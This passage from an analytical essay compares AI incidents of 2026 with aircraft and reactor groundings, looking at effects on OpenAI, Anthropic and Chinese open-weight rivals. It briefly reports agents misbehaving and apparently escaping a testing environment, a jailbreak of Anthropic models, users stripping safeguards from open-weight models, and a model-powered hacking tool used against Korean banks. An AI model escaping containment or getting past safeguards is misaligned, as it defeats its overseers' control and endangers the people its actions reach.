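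The attack had no demonstrable effect on OpenAI's position against its rivals. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Tech.eu, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's total at 1.2 billion on September 29, 2026, eleven weeks after the attack. Google's Gemini app went from 650 million monthly users to a billion in the year to October 2026, according to the trade site PPC Land. Both grew by about half. However, OpenAI counts weekly users and Google monthly ones, and neither company's figures isolate July and August, so a dip of a few weeks could have gone unnoticed. No public evidence links a change in OpenAI's revenue to the attack either.

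OpenAI's releases don't show a setback. Four months after the break-in, its GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI.

It isn't surprising that customers stayed, since the agents misbehaved during a test and nobody's chatbot or coding tool stopped working. Customers worried about safety would also have struggled to find a safer lab, because AI labs in general can't guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The investigators had access to OpenAI's records but not its competitors', so a rival might have had a smaller incident that no outsider has examined.

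### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Anthropic had launched them three days earlier (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone.

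Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details, but that the company understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor software flaws that experts already knew about, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of this. Its models went back on the market on July 1.

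The order is the closest AI has come to an aircraft grounding, though it was not itself an accident. No public data show how many customers switched, where they went or whether they returned. Few probably switched. The new models had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone can have built much on them. Anthropic's other models kept running, so customers could fall back on those without changing supplier, which is roughly what saved Samsung after its phone fires. OpenAI, the obvious alternative, had also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 at first because the government asked it to, according to Lawfare. Whatever Anthropic lost, it had the highest score on Epoch's index by November.

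The suspension would have done far more harm if it had come six months after launch. An insurer that had spent those months moving its claims software to Fable 5 and testing the results would have faced the choice airlines faced in 2019, between waiting for a product it had planned around and paying to switch. Most customers would wait out a nineteen-day suspension, but on June 12 nobody knew how long it would last.

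Two features of the order had no parallel in the older cases. It cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from the models they were supposed to be improving, whereas De Havilland's engineers could work on the Comet while it was grounded. The order also singled out foreigners. German and Japanese companies learned that Washington could cut off their access to an American model in an evening, over a dispute they had no part in. People in China drew a similar lesson about Nvidia's chips. If foreign customers start to keep an alternative in reserve, American developers will lose some sales even without an accident, and those losses would take a while to show up.

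### Did Chinese developers gain?

Customers who leave an American developer can choose from good Chinese models. Many are open-weight, and Raschka estimates that the best of those are only about three months behind. In November, after a seven-month investigation, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that American companies from startups to the Fortune 500 use Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

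Their three examples are Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. One assistant handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the uses as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

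The events of 2026 cannot have caused all of this, because some of it came first. The chairmen opened their investigation in April 2026, two months before Anthropic's withdrawal and three before the Hugging Face attack. Their House Homeland Security Committee letter to Airbnb that month quotes the company's chief executive, Brian Chesky, calling Qwen "fast and cheap" in October 2025. So the rivals' challenge began before the accident, as Boeing's did.

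Companies don't cite accidents as a reason either. The chairmen attribute the trend to low prices, easy customisation and performance close to that of leading American systems. They named capability, cost and customisation again in a July 31 letter to DoorDash, sent after both events, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026). They consider the trend a threat to national security and have no interest in flattering Chinese products, so I'm inclined to believe their explanation of why the products sell.

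Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer anything, though, so "sell" is the wrong word. Anyone can download an open-weight model. China has gained in the United States if a lead means share of use, but these two customers added nothing to its share of sales. The chairmen think payment will come later, citing new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

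The events of June and July may also have added some customers, but showing this would take monthly counts of who uses which models, and the committees found that much of the use is hard to track. Companies don't have to register downloads, and a model that one firm has adapted and renamed may end up in another firm's product. Raschka's three-month figure can't settle the question because it is a single estimate at a single date. A narrowing gap would also have other possible explanations. For example, the chairmen accuse major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train on them.

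Cruise is the only one of these cases in which a Chinese company demonstrably picked up business that an American company had lost, and that business began with 100 taxis.

In late September and early October 2026, hackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks. The chairmen, relying on public reports, write that the attacker used a hacking tool developed in China and powered by a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Although this was deliberate misuse and not an accident, this kind of attack might frighten customers away from Chinese models. No figures yet show that it did.

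### How AI differs from aircraft and reactors

The table sets the AI cases beside two of the groundings.

| Product | Time off the market | Nearest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland Comet | four years | propeller aircraft |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 20 months | A320neo, with a queue of about nine years |
| Cruise robotaxi | never returned | Waymo, with a waiting list |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 days | older Claude models, or a rival's |

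A robotaxi failure affects its maker and rivals more like an aircraft failure than a chatbot failure. A city's regulator has to let robotaxis back on the road one company at a time, and a rival has to build cars before it can carry passengers.

A developer can patch a model in days, but even a short loss of time can matter because head starts in AI are short. De Havilland lost four years of a lead of about six. If Anthropic was three months ahead of the best Chinese open-weight model in June, 19 days was about a fifth of its lead. A three-month absence, which would matter little for an airliner, would have erased that lead, at least if work on the next model had also stopped.

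The patches are also partial, so a developer can close the hole that an attacker or an agent found and put the model back on sale with others still open. De Havilland, by contrast, found the Comet's fault and built a cabin without it. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent more incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

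AI customers can switch suppliers faster than airlines can. A company that reaches a model over the internet may need only to point its software at another supplier and check the results, with no pilots to retrain. It can switch back just as easily, so a rival that gains customers this way may not keep them. But a company that has customised a downloaded open-weight model and built it into its products may need months to replace it, by the chairmen's estimate. Makers of open-weight models also have more spare capacity than Airbus ever did, because a new customer can download a copy at once and needs only enough chips to run it. Of the rivals that could benefit from an American accident, these makers seem best placed to keep the customers they gain, though they may earn little from them.

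A disaster affects a maker differently when copies of its model stay in use. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 for every customer on the evening the order arrived, but nobody can do that to a model that thousands of people have downloaded. In September 2026, according to the House report, an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from China's Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Users can strip out such a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. If one of these models caused a disaster, its maker would lose no time to a shutdown, because nobody could shut the model down. Governments would have to act against its users or against everything from the same country. The House chairmen already want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure,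 whichever company made them.

An AI developer's rivals may share its fault. Fear after Chernobyl stopped Western reactors that didn't have its flaw, but the weakness in AI agents seems to be common to the whole industry, so a customer who leaves one developer after an escape gets no safer by joining another. If customers believed this, an accident at one company would reduce sales at all of them, as a 2007 recall of painted trains did for other makers of Thomas toys. Judging by user figures from the autumn of 2026, most customers either don't believe it or don't mind.
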